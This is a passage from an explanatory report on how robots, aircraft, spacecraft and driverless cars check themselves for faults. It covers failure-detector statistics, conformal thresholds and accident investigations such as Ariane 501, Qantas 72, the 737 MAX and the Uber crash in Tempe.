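Conformal prediction limits how often the monitor raises an alarm during a successful run, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would satisfy a 5% limit while catching only 5% of the failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee about detecting failures would require recordings of failures, which can be dangerous to collect and can't cover everything that might go wrong.

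The guarantee also assumes that the robot works in conditions like those of the calibration runs. This assumption fails in unfamiliar situations, where an alarm matters most. Xu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to wipe up a spill with a white or grey towel, then gave it a green one. They also gave a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, many of their monitors flagged most of the runs in these tests, and at times nearly every successful one. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of those successes were so slow and jerky that they perhaps deserved an alarm.

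The monitors did better after the team recalibrated them with successful runs from the new setting. But engineers can recalibrate only if they know about the green towel in advance. A change could also lower the scores of failing runs, so that the monitor misses them.

A robot's calibration goes out of date as the robot keeps learning. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies a robot that adds new experiences to a memory and acts on its own only while its predicted uncertainty is below a threshold. The paper proves a limit on the risk of failing the task, which is more useful than a limit on false alarms, but engineers must recalibrate the threshold with fresh runs after every memory update. The limit also becomes weaker if the robot badly underestimates its large errors.

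### How well do the detectors work?

Xu and colleagues tested nine signals on four simulated tasks, with up to 2,000 runs per condition. They tested all of them except STAC, which was too slow, on the two towel tasks with real robots, with 20 to 50 runs per condition. In the unfamiliar simulations, they moved the camera up by 10 centimetres partway through. They measured balanced accuracy (50% for random guessing), which is the average of the share of failures that a monitor flags and the share of successes that it doesn't flag.

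The best signal in each condition averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. These figures somewhat overstate the performance an engineer could expect, because the best signal varied between conditions and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which to use. logpZO was the most consistent signal.

FIPER, a failure detector published by Römer and colleagues in 2025, raises an alarm only when, over several recent steps, the robot's observations have been unfamiliar and its plans scattered. A new object that the robot can handle shouldn't trigger it, nor should a moment of hesitation in a familiar place. The team tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Its balanced accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. It ranged from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing the chair.

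The choice of threshold made a large difference, as the table shows. The last column gives the average time of a correct alarm as a share of the task's time limit.

| Alarm condition | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarm rate | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Separate limit at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals high | Conformal, varies with time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
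| Both signals high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |

Römer and colleagues' main results use the threshold in the top row, which the conformal guarantee does not cover. That threshold limits the chance of a false alarm at each moment separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows over a run. With a 5% chance at each of 20 independent moments, for example, 64% of successful runs would set off an alarm.

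Even the conformal thresholds produced false alarm rates of 13% and 16% with both signals, above the team's limits, which ranged from 1% to 10%. The altered objects and starting positions in the test runs probably contributed, as did the small number of calibration runs.

An alarm at 30% of the time allowed comes 18 seconds into a task with a one-minute limit, which is too late if the robot drops a glass after 15 seconds. Gu and colleagues therefore marked the moment in each failed run when a person would say that the robot had failed or needed help. They concluded that their detector could potentially raise the alarm before that moment.

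#### Detecting failure at new tasks

FIPER monitors robots that have learned one task. Gu and colleagues wanted a detector that would also work on tasks it had no recordings of, so they trained one on some tasks and tested it on others, using three vision-language-action models in simulation and one on a real arm. They measured the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, which is 50% for a detector that does no better than guessing.

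On new simulated tasks, the better version of the detector averaged 78.0%, compared with 73.9% for the best alternative. It led on two of the four combinations of model and test, while other methods did better on the remaining two. The models' confidence in their own output predicted failure poorly, averaging between 54% and 62%. The network's internal values therefore contained information about failure that its confidence largely did not reflect.

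The team recorded the real arm succeeding 30 times and failing 30 times at each of 13 tasks, and the detector again did best on the tasks held back for testing. Recording 390 failures is practical when the worst result is a dropped block, but it would not be for a robot that handles knives or lifts patients.

More recent detectors reportedly perform better still. *ActProbe* claims to beat earlier methods by 9.0% in early detection on new tasks, and to raise alarms before a person could see the failure. It also predicted failures on a real robot that was picking up objects. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues report that using disagreement among networks to detect failures gave an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show which detector is better.

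### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 episodes, and its monitor detects 90% of failures but also flags 5% of successes. The monitor catches 18 failures and raises 49 false alarms among the 980 successes, so only 18 of its 67 alarms, or about 27%, are correct.

This is much better than any result in the table above. The next table applies the same calculation to two of FIPER's settings, first for a robot that fails 2% of the time and then for one that fails half the time, as a vision-language-action model might at a new task. It assumes the monitors' error rates stay the same.

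| Monitor | Failures per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical (90% detected, 5% false) | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| FIPER, sensitive (91%, 35%) | 20 | 18 | 343 | 5% |
| FIPER, conformal (72%, 16%) | 20 | 14 | 157 | 8% |
| Hypothetical (90%, 5%) | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| FIPER, sensitive (91%, 35%) | 500 | 455 | 175 | 72% |
| FIPER, conformal (72%, 16%) | 500 | 360 | 80 | 82% |

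Today's detectors are therefore most useful for robots that fail often. As a robot improves, a smaller share of the detector's alarms will be right, even if the detector works as well as before.

If the robot fails 2% of the time, the hypothetical monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8% for half of its alarms to be right. Engineers would need at least 54 successful calibration runs to guarantee that rate, and new runs whenever the conditions changed.

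### The Munich robot that stops when unsure

In November 2026, the Technical University of Munich announced a robot that stops and waits for help when it can't work out how to proceed. A person then works through the movement with it, and the robot learns from the new data. According to the idw press release *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), Ralf Römer and Angela Schoellig's team combined this ability with a way to learn new skills without losing old ones.

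The release closely matches two papers that the group published earlier in the year. The self-assessment is probably the method that measures disagreement among networks. The learning method resembles *CLARE*, which Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation and on five real tasks. Training a network on a new task normally changes the connections it uses for old tasks, so it gets worse at the old ones. CLARE leaves the original network unchanged and adds small modules called adapters, which increase its size by about 2% per task.

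To choose an adapter, the software keeps a small network for each task the robot has learned, trained to reproduce the main model's internal values during that task. The network that reproduces the current values most accurately indicates which task the situation most resembles. The reproduction error is another measure of distance from the training data, but the software always selects the closest match, even a poor one. With only this method, a robot that had never learned to fold a shirt would try to do it using the skill that seemed closest, so it also needs a separate uncertainty score to determine when to stop.

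The release reports that training the robot on situations where it is uncertain reduces the amount of training by "up to 20%". In the uncertainty paper, average success on three real tasks was 47% when the team chose demonstrations by uncertainty, compared with 39% for the same number of demonstrations chosen otherwise. This is good evidence that the uncertainty score identifies gaps in what the robot has learned, but it doesn't show how often the robot stops when it should or how often it stops for no reason.

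Some of the release's other claims go beyond these measurements. According to the release, the robot can keep learning without "putting people at risk", but stopping can itself be dangerous, as it was for the delivery robot in the middle of a road. The university's page about the robot (2026) describes it as learning "without forgetting anything", whereas *CLARE* claims only to avoid catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier skills. Schoellig's remark that people who work with such robots every day become more confident in the systems and their safety is an opinion about users rather than a measured result.

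### Does an alarm improve the result?

A correct alarm helps only if it comes in time and the robot or a person then does something better. If every true alarm from the hypothetical monitor led to a rescue, the monitor would prevent 18 failures and cause 49 needless stops. That is worthwhile if a failure is more than 49/18, or about 2.7, times as bad as a needless stop. If half the alarms came too late, this threshold would double to 5.4. The monitor would probably be worth using on a robot that carries glasses, but perhaps not on one that sorts sponges.

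Human help can also make a monitor look better than it is, because people can rescue a struggling robot regardless of why they stepped in. A fair experiment would compare the monitor with the same number of requests for help made at random. With 67 random requests per 1,000 episodes, a person would attend only one or two of the 20 failures, compared with 18 for the monitor. The experiment should count both completed tasks and damage, since a robot could avoid every failure by leaving every task unfinished.

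A robot can also use conformal prediction to decide when to ask for help. Xu and colleagues describe a system by Ren and colleagues in which a language model plans the robot's actions. Conformal prediction produces a set of plausible actions instead of a single choice, and the robot asks a person if the set is ambiguous. When someone says "put the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the table, the person gets a specific question, which is more useful than a general alarm.

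The clearest improvement with these detectors came from training. The rise from 39% to 47% came from people giving demonstrations where the robot was most uncertain, rather than from rescuing it during a task. *ActProbe* similarly reports that its failure predictions let a robot learn by trial and error with 2.9 times fewer interactions. A false alarm does much less harm during training, since it leads to one unnecessary demonstration and nobody has to rush to the robot.

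A robot can also use its confidence to choose a tool before it starts a task. A robot that could reach a ball with either a stick or a hook might choose the one it can control more confidently, and so avoid a failure that a monitor would only have detected later. METATOOL, the European project on tool-inventing robots, studied this kind of choice. CORDIS's *A metapredictive model of synthetic awareness for enabling tool invention* lists two papers by Ajith Anil Meera and Pablo Lanillos on choosing tools this way, another on adapting a controller's confidence in itself, and prototype code for a simplified "metacognitive agent". The entry gives no success rates, so it doesn't show whether monitoring uncertainty made the robots better at their tasks.

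A robot that is in doubt can also look again. Researchers at MIT tested this with UQ-DAAAM, a memory system for robots that stores a written description of each object on a three-dimensional map. An earlier version had labelled a grey chimney as a squirrel, and the mistake could have stayed in its memory indefinitely. Infobae's *Un nuevo sistema del MIT permite que los robots detecten y corrijan* (2026) explains that the new version combines the model's confidence in its words with how well they agree with descriptions from other angles. If the result is too uncertain, the system searches for more useful images, such as a later one with smoke coming out of the chimney.

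OKDIARIO's *Confundía una chimenea con una ardilla* (2026) reports that the system rechecked 6,324 of 18,298 objects and resolved 92.3% of the uncertain cases, with at most two extra descriptions each. When it chose the extra images at random, it resolved only 5.6%, so most of the benefit came from how it selected them. The share of correct answers to descriptive questions rose from 71.1% to 76.1%, although the best alternative came within 1.8 points of that. This gain of only five points suggests that many of the resolved cases did not affect the answers. The tests used recorded journeys, so they measured whether the robot's memory was more accurate, but not whether a robot using it would make fewer mistakes.

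## What has happened when aircraft and spacecraft check and correct themselves?

Aviation and spaceflight have the longest record of machines that check themselves. Aircraft computers were comparing sensors and overriding commands long before learning robots had failure detectors, and official investigators have examined many of the cases that went wrong. Some pilots survived because software took over, but in some crashes an automatic correction flew the aircraft towards the ground.

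### A simple controller behind a complex one

Many of these systems resemble the Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple one that performs less well but that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controls have a backup derived from the older, well-tried controls of the 747.

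The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 metres a second and must not cross a boundary. Its simple controller only brakes, at 4 metres per second squared, so from full speed it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. Checking the position and switching take up to 0.4 seconds, in which the drone covers another 8 metres. If the measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor must switch when the boundary appears to be 63 metres away.

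The complex controller can then have almost any error without sending the drone over the boundary. But the guarantee depends on the braking, the delay and the position error. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 3 metres per second squared, the drone needs 67 metres to stop and may overshoot by 17 metres.

The monitor and the switch must also work when they are needed. Suppose the complex controller heads for the boundary on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two failures are unrelated, the drone crosses the boundary once in a million flights. But if one in ten of the controller's errors comes from a false position reading that the monitor also uses, the drone crosses about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault disables both the system and its protection.

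A monitor can also cause an accident, as with the delivery robot that stopped in the road. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn that checking and corrective action both add complexity and may introduce new hazards. They still recommend the approach, and note that an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft endorses it.

### Pulling up before the ground

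The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, provides the strongest evidence for self-monitoring and world models. Here the complex controller is the pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, become disoriented or concentrate on a target for too long, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such accidents account for 75% of F-16 fatalities.

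The system uses a stored terrain map and a model of the aircraft's performance. The navigation system locates the aircraft on the map, and the software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, rolling its wings level and pulling up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g). The software compares this path with the terrain below and ahead, adding a margin for errors in the map and the position. The system takes control and carries out the recovery only when the predicted path would barely clear the ground.

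A simplified calculation shows how late the system can act. An F-16 diving at an angle of 30 degrees and a speed of 250 metres a second loses 125 metres of height each second. A 5 g pull-up accelerates it upwards at about 40 metres per second squared, after allowing for gravity, so its path follows part of a circle with a radius of 250² / 40, or about 1,560 metres. The aircraft loses 1,560 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres before it is level. If it first takes a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 metres. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is about 335 metres above flat ground, plus the safety margin.

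A warning that relied on the pilot to pull up would have to sound earlier. For a pilot who took three seconds to respond, it would have to sound 375 metres higher, where fighter pilots often dive on purpose. Most of these warnings would probably be false, as with the robot monitors, because real emergencies are rare. Because Auto GCAS acts automatically, it can wait until almost any attentive pilot would already have pulled up. This is the main way its designers limited nuisance activations. They also ranked their requirements, putting "do no harm" first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third.

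Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override the system, and Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* explains that the pilot can take back control once the aircraft is out of danger. Both features limit the harm from a mistaken activation.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Its web page is undated, so the total may have risen. This is a count of rescues, not a comparison of crash rates, so someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. That judgement is unusually reliable when the flight data show an aircraft diving at the ground and the pilot not responding. The count leaves out any harm from mistaken activations, but mistaken activations would have to be frequent and serious to outweigh 12 lives saved.

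The laboratory also states that the system can prevent 98% of these ground collisions. Combined with the 75% figure, that would mean preventing nearly three quarters of F-16 fatalities, though the 98% is the developer's own estimate. Other forces evidently find the evidence persuasive. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit the system to two more types of aircraft, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported in December that Israel would fit it to its F-16s.

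Auto GCAS has an easier task than most robots. Hills don't move, so engineers can map them in advance, and they understand well how an F-16 flies. The system needs to predict only one manoeuvre. It doesn't protect against other aircraft, because they aren't on the map.

### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a number the guidance software used to check its own calibration.

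Two inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, measured the Ariane 5 rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, each unit aligned itself by working out which way was down and which way was north, and calculated a figure called the horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was. This calculation assumed that the rocket was standing still and served no purpose after lift-off, but the software continued it for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had wanted this feature on earlier Ariane rockets so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it.

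Ariane 5 also gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, for which the software had been adequate. The horizontal bias grew too large for a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they reasoned that these values could never become too large.

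The active unit responded to the error by reporting a failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor, as its specification required. This is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since a healthy spare can take over. But the standby unit had identical software and had measured the same movement, so it had already shut down for the same reason, at most a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the force of the air tore the boosters away.

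Two false conclusions about the machine's own condition led to the crash. Each unit's software treated a design error as a hardware failure and shut down working hardware, and the main computer treated a fault report as a measurement of the rocket's orientation. A third identical unit would have shut down too. A backup with independently written software might have kept working. The original units might also have kept working if, as the Board suggested, their specification had required them to keep supplying their best estimate. A plausibility check in the main computer could have rejected the fault report, but the computer would still have needed guidance from another source.

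The Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have exposed the fault. It also criticised the assumption that software is correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming the opposite. According to the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency decided to switch off the alignment function after lift-off. It also decided to stop the processor from shutting down when it detects a fault, and this less drastic response to self-diagnosis made the rocket safer in this respect.

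### Qantas Flight 72

Ariane's two units failed together. On Qantas Flight 72, only one of three units was faulty, and the other two supplied correct data throughout.

The aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008. Its flight computers had flight-envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits. One limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers lower the nose to prevent this.

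The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the computers combined the three readings. They normally checked all three for consistency and used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, they ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for nearly every kind of error, but a false value could get through if the faulty unit produced a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first.

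The first unit produced spikes of 50.625 degrees when the true angle was about 2.1 degrees. Those two values average about 26 degrees, far too high for an airliner in cruise. The computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed within three minutes.

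The faulty unit's self-test correctly marked its data on the aircraft's orientation as invalid, but it missed the most important part of the problem and continued to mark the angle of attack data as valid. The ATSB also found that the unit sent false fault reports about other equipment, including both GPS receivers. The crew therefore had to deal with a long list of warnings, some of them about working equipment.

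Maintenance data show that all three flight computers had recorded a problem with the first unit's data about two minutes before the first dive, yet they continued to use its angle of attack. The existing sensors were enough to prevent the accident. If the computers had taken the middle of the three readings, they would have used 2.1 degrees, regardless of when the spikes occurred.

The design had otherwise worked well. The ATSB knew of no other dive caused by the flaw in more than 28 million flight hours. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, incorrect data from any one unit no longer affects it.

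### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic correction called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle of attack became too high in certain conditions, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

On 29 October 2018, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT) published its findings in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes the committee's conclusion that MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, which made it "vulnerable to erroneous input from that sensor". Five months later, a similar malfunction led to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people, according to HeraldNet's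 *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Aviation authorities then grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS responded to a stall that wasn't happening because its angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The aircraft had a second one, but MCAS didn't compare the two. A comparison couldn't have shown which sensor was wrong, but it would have revealed the disagreement, and MCAS could then have switched itself off and let the pilots fly without it. Boeing later changed the software to compare the sensors and to limit repeated corrections.

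Suppose one sensor reads 50.6 degrees and every other sensor correctly reads 2.1, much like the readings on Qantas 72. The value the aircraft uses then depends heavily on its rule for combining sensors.

| Rule | Angle used |
|---|---|
| Use one sensor, which happens to be the faulty one | 50.6° |
| Average the faulty sensor with a correct one | 26.4° |
| Compare two sensors and switch off if they disagree | None |
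| Take the middle of three readings | 2.1° |

Even a rule that rejects the sensor that disagrees with the other two fails if those two go wrong in the same way. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles during a climb. All three were of the same type and exposed to the same icy air, so they weren't independent checks. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the aircraft pitched down until the crew intervened.

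Boeing also relied on the 737 MAX's pilots as a safeguard, expecting them to recognise an MCAS failure and counteract it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* explains that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that, according to the Indonesian findings, nobody had told the crew how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction. In Simplex terms, the pilots were the fallback, and Boeing had not established that they would respond in time.

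### Remote Agent

The accidents all involved fixed rules for particular readings. NASA tested a much more ambitious kind of self-monitoring in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 probe for parts of several days. The software had a planner, an executive that carried out the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone.

Livingstone used a model of the spacecraft's components, the states each could be in and how they affected one another. A valve, for example, might be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. After each command, Livingstone compared the sensor readings with those the model predicted. If they differed, it looked for the most probable combination of faults that would explain the readings.

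Suppose the software commands a small thruster to fire, but the gyroscope shows no rotation. The thruster valve may be stuck closed, or the gyroscope may have failed. If valves stick closed once in 1,000 firings and gyroscopes fail once in 10,000, the valve is ten times as likely to be the cause. Livingstone could then use the same model to find another way to turn the spacecraft, such as firing different thrusters. Engineers had to describe each component correctly, but they didn't have to write a separate rule for each combination of faults.

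The team tested this by feeding Remote Agent false data that imitated faults. In one case an electronics unit appeared to have stopped responding, and the software reactivated it. It also recognised that a sensor was giving false information, and compensated for a thruster that appeared to be stuck off. The software made these diagnoses on a working spacecraft, but the engineers had chosen faults that they knew its model could represent. They didn't test conventional protection on the same faults, so the test can't show that the model-based approach was better.

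Remote Agent also had an unplanned fault. On the second day, it failed to turn off the spacecraft's ion engine because two parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for the other to act first. The deadlock depended on a rare coincidence of timing that had not occurred in extensive ground tests. People on the ground noticed the problem and stopped the experiment, then ran a shorter version a few days later that completed the remaining tests.

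Livingstone couldn't diagnose the deadlock because its model described valves, switches and sensors, but not the software running the spacecraft. Adding the software to the model would have helped only if the diagnosis program could still run and act after the executive had stopped. A watchdog timer, a much simpler device, might have worked better. It is a separate counter that the main software must reset every few seconds. If the software stalls, the counter runs out and triggers a restart or a safe mode. The timer can't identify the fault, but it can run independently of the code that failed.

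### A landing without a pilot's hands

A recent emergency in Colorado shows that an automatic system can be wrong about its situation and still act safely. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure. Garmin's Autoland system, which is meant to land a small aircraft when its pilot can't, took over once the pressure fell below a safe level. It chose an airport near Denver, contacted air traffic control and landed the aircraft. It was the system's first activation in service, according to AIN (2026), an aviation news publication.

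The pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, but chose to leave Autoland engaged. Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса* reports that the automatic message to air traffic control described the crew as incapacitated, which the operator later said was untrue. The system had inferred the pilots' condition from the cabin pressure. On the 737 MAX, a false reading made the correction dangerous, but in Colorado, landing at a nearby airport was reasonable whether or not the pilots were conscious, and they could take back control.

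One landing can't show how often Autoland would succeed, and conscious pilots might well have landed safely without it. AIN's *Content Archive* (2026) reports that the system was on more than 2,000 aircraft by August 2026, so more evidence should follow.

### Guards that don't trust the neural network

Conventional software can fail in these ways, and neural networks are much harder to understand. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can still use neural networks, provided the safety of the whole system doesn't depend on them. They call this the dependability perspective and contrast it with attempts to make the network itself trustworthy through better training and testing.

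Their argument starts from the limits of testing. A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this standard would therefore take about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Even 1,000 copies running continuously would need more than a century.

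Aircraft manufacturers avoid this problem by also examining the design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, then *n* hours without a failure can justify expecting about 10*n* more. But this confidence requires understanding in detail how the system works, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a simpler component should guard the network, and that engineers should verify that component by conventional means. They regard proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI, described earlier, as speculative.

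A guard of this kind can work well when the limit is easy to measure. For example, a neural network might fly a drone while a conventional navigation system checks that it stays within its permitted airspace and a conventional autopilot turns it back if it doesn't. The network's mistakes about what is in front of the camera don't affect the check. Auto GCAS has the same advantage because it calculates the danger from a map and the laws of motion, but learned safety filters lack it because they use a neural network to predict the danger as well.

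The guard is less useful if it relies on the network's output. If the network fails to detect a person in the drone's landing area, a guard that receives only the network's list of objects will also approve the landing. This is another common-cause failure, and formally verifying the guard's calculations won't prevent it.

Engineers could give the guard a different perception system, but some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so the two may still fail together. If each system failed once in 10,000 cases and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic. Joint failures may be far more frequent, and there is no feasible way to prove that they aren't.

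They suggest a more modest use for diverse neural networks, as the middle layer between the main controller and a conventional guard. Nuclear power stations have similar layers: a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the others fail. The middle layer doesn't have to be extremely reliable, because its purpose is to make shutdowns rare.

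Suppose a drone's main controller creates a dangerous situation once in 100 hours, and the middle layer resolves nine out of ten. The conventional guard then has to act once in 1,000 hours. If it fails in one in a million of those cases, an accident occurs about once in a billion hours. Without the middle layer, the guard would have to act ten times as often, and there would be ten times as many accidents. This holds only if the guard is just as reliable in the difficult cases that the other layers couldn't handle.

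Aviation's safety record also depends on what people do after something goes wrong. Airlines report incidents, independent investigators publish the causes, and regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet. Airbus corrected its angle-of-attack algorithm after one accident in 28 million flight hours. A company that copied the onboard checks but kept its failures secret would lose much of this benefit.

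The hardest cases for this approach are those in which only a neural network can recognise the danger. A conventional guard may detect an obstacle without identifying it, but it might do so too late to do anything except brake hard or swerve. Making the guard more sensitive causes more false alarms. If engineers add a neural network to help it distinguish a person from a cardboard box, it becomes more accurate on average, but they can't verify the new guard as thoroughly as the conventional one.

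## Do self-checks and world models prevent crashes by driverless vehicles?

Aircraft computers mostly guard against dangers they can measure, such as a low altitude or a steep angle. A driverless car also has to recognise what is around it, such as a woman pushing a bicycle, a closed slip road or water too deep to drive through. Checks for broken hardware help little with this. In the best-documented failures on the road, the hardware worked, but the software either modelled the street wrongly or modelled it correctly and responded badly.

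### What the car monitors and how it stops

A driverless car checks its own equipment many times a second. Software looks for missing or late data from each camera, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). It also looks for signs of a dirty lens or a misaligned sensor. The main computer and its backup exchange regular signals, so one can take over if the other stops responding. The car also compares its estimated position with the lane markings and buildings on a stored map.

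Other checks concern operating conditions. A company might approve its cars for mapped city streets in rain but not in snow. The car or the staff who supervise the fleet then need a way to tell when it starts to snow.

A driverless car's fallback depends on the fault. If one of many cameras fails, the car may be able to finish its trip at a lower speed. If the main computer fails, the backup may be able to do little more than stay in lane and brake. A car that can't finish its trip has to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop.

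A car that stops in a quiet street is a nuisance, but one that stops on a level crossing is in serious danger, so engineers often want the car to pull over rather than stop immediately. To pull over, it may have to drive perhaps another 100 metres with equipment or software that may just have failed. Choosing between the two therefore depends on a correct diagnosis of the fault.

### What the rules require

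United Nations Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorway-type roads while a person stays ready to take over. The car must detect when it has a fault or reaches the limits of its operating conditions, and then ask the driver to take control. If the driver hasn't responded after 10 seconds, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared with its hazard lights on. At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres during those 10 seconds and about another 160 metres while it brakes. Manufacturers also need a strategy for fog and other conditions that shorten the sensors' range, such as slowing the car or preventing the driver from switching the system on.

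A 2022 European Union regulation sets similar requirements for vehicles with no driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, but the government does not plan to implement the Act fully until the second half of 2027. The UN's vehicle forum had scheduled a vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation for driverless systems.

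No US federal standard requires a driverless car to monitor itself or to reach a minimal risk condition, although California requires the second for its driverless permits. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no fixed steering wheel or pedals. It certified that they met all applicable federal standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit the same day, which will consider how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to the car.

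ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronics and software. A car with no faults can still be dangerous because low sun hides a cyclist from a working camera, or because its developers didn't account for people who cross the road away from a crossing. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for such situations, make the known ones safe, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable, but they can't use the standard to confirm that they have found them all.

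### A pedestrian without a history

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg on the evening of 18 March 2018, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the driving system had recorded no faults.

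The car had plenty of time to react. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the car's radar detected Herzberg roughly six seconds before the impact, and its lidar detected her soon afterwards. But the software couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. For about five seconds, its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object.

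The label determined the path the software predicted for her. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car, and that an unknown object would stay still. The software could have used her earlier positions to correct these predictions, but it discarded them each time the label changed and recomputed her trajectory from scratch, as the mailing-list post *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* describes.

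Suppose a pedestrian is walking towards a car's path at 1.4 metres a second and is 4.2 metres from it three seconds before the car arrives. Software that has tracked her for two seconds has recorded 2.8 metres of sideways movement, so it can predict that she will reach the path just as the car does. If the software discards her earlier positions, it has only her current position and cannot calculate her speed. It then falls back on its assumption for an "unknown object" and predicts that she will stay 4.2 metres away. A second later she is 2.8 metres away, but the software changes her label and starts the calculation again.

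The world model was therefore wrong about her movement as well as her identity, and the error about movement mattered more, because a car can avoid something that is about to cross its path without knowing whether it is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The NTSB found that the repeated changes left the system "unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog USA, 2019).

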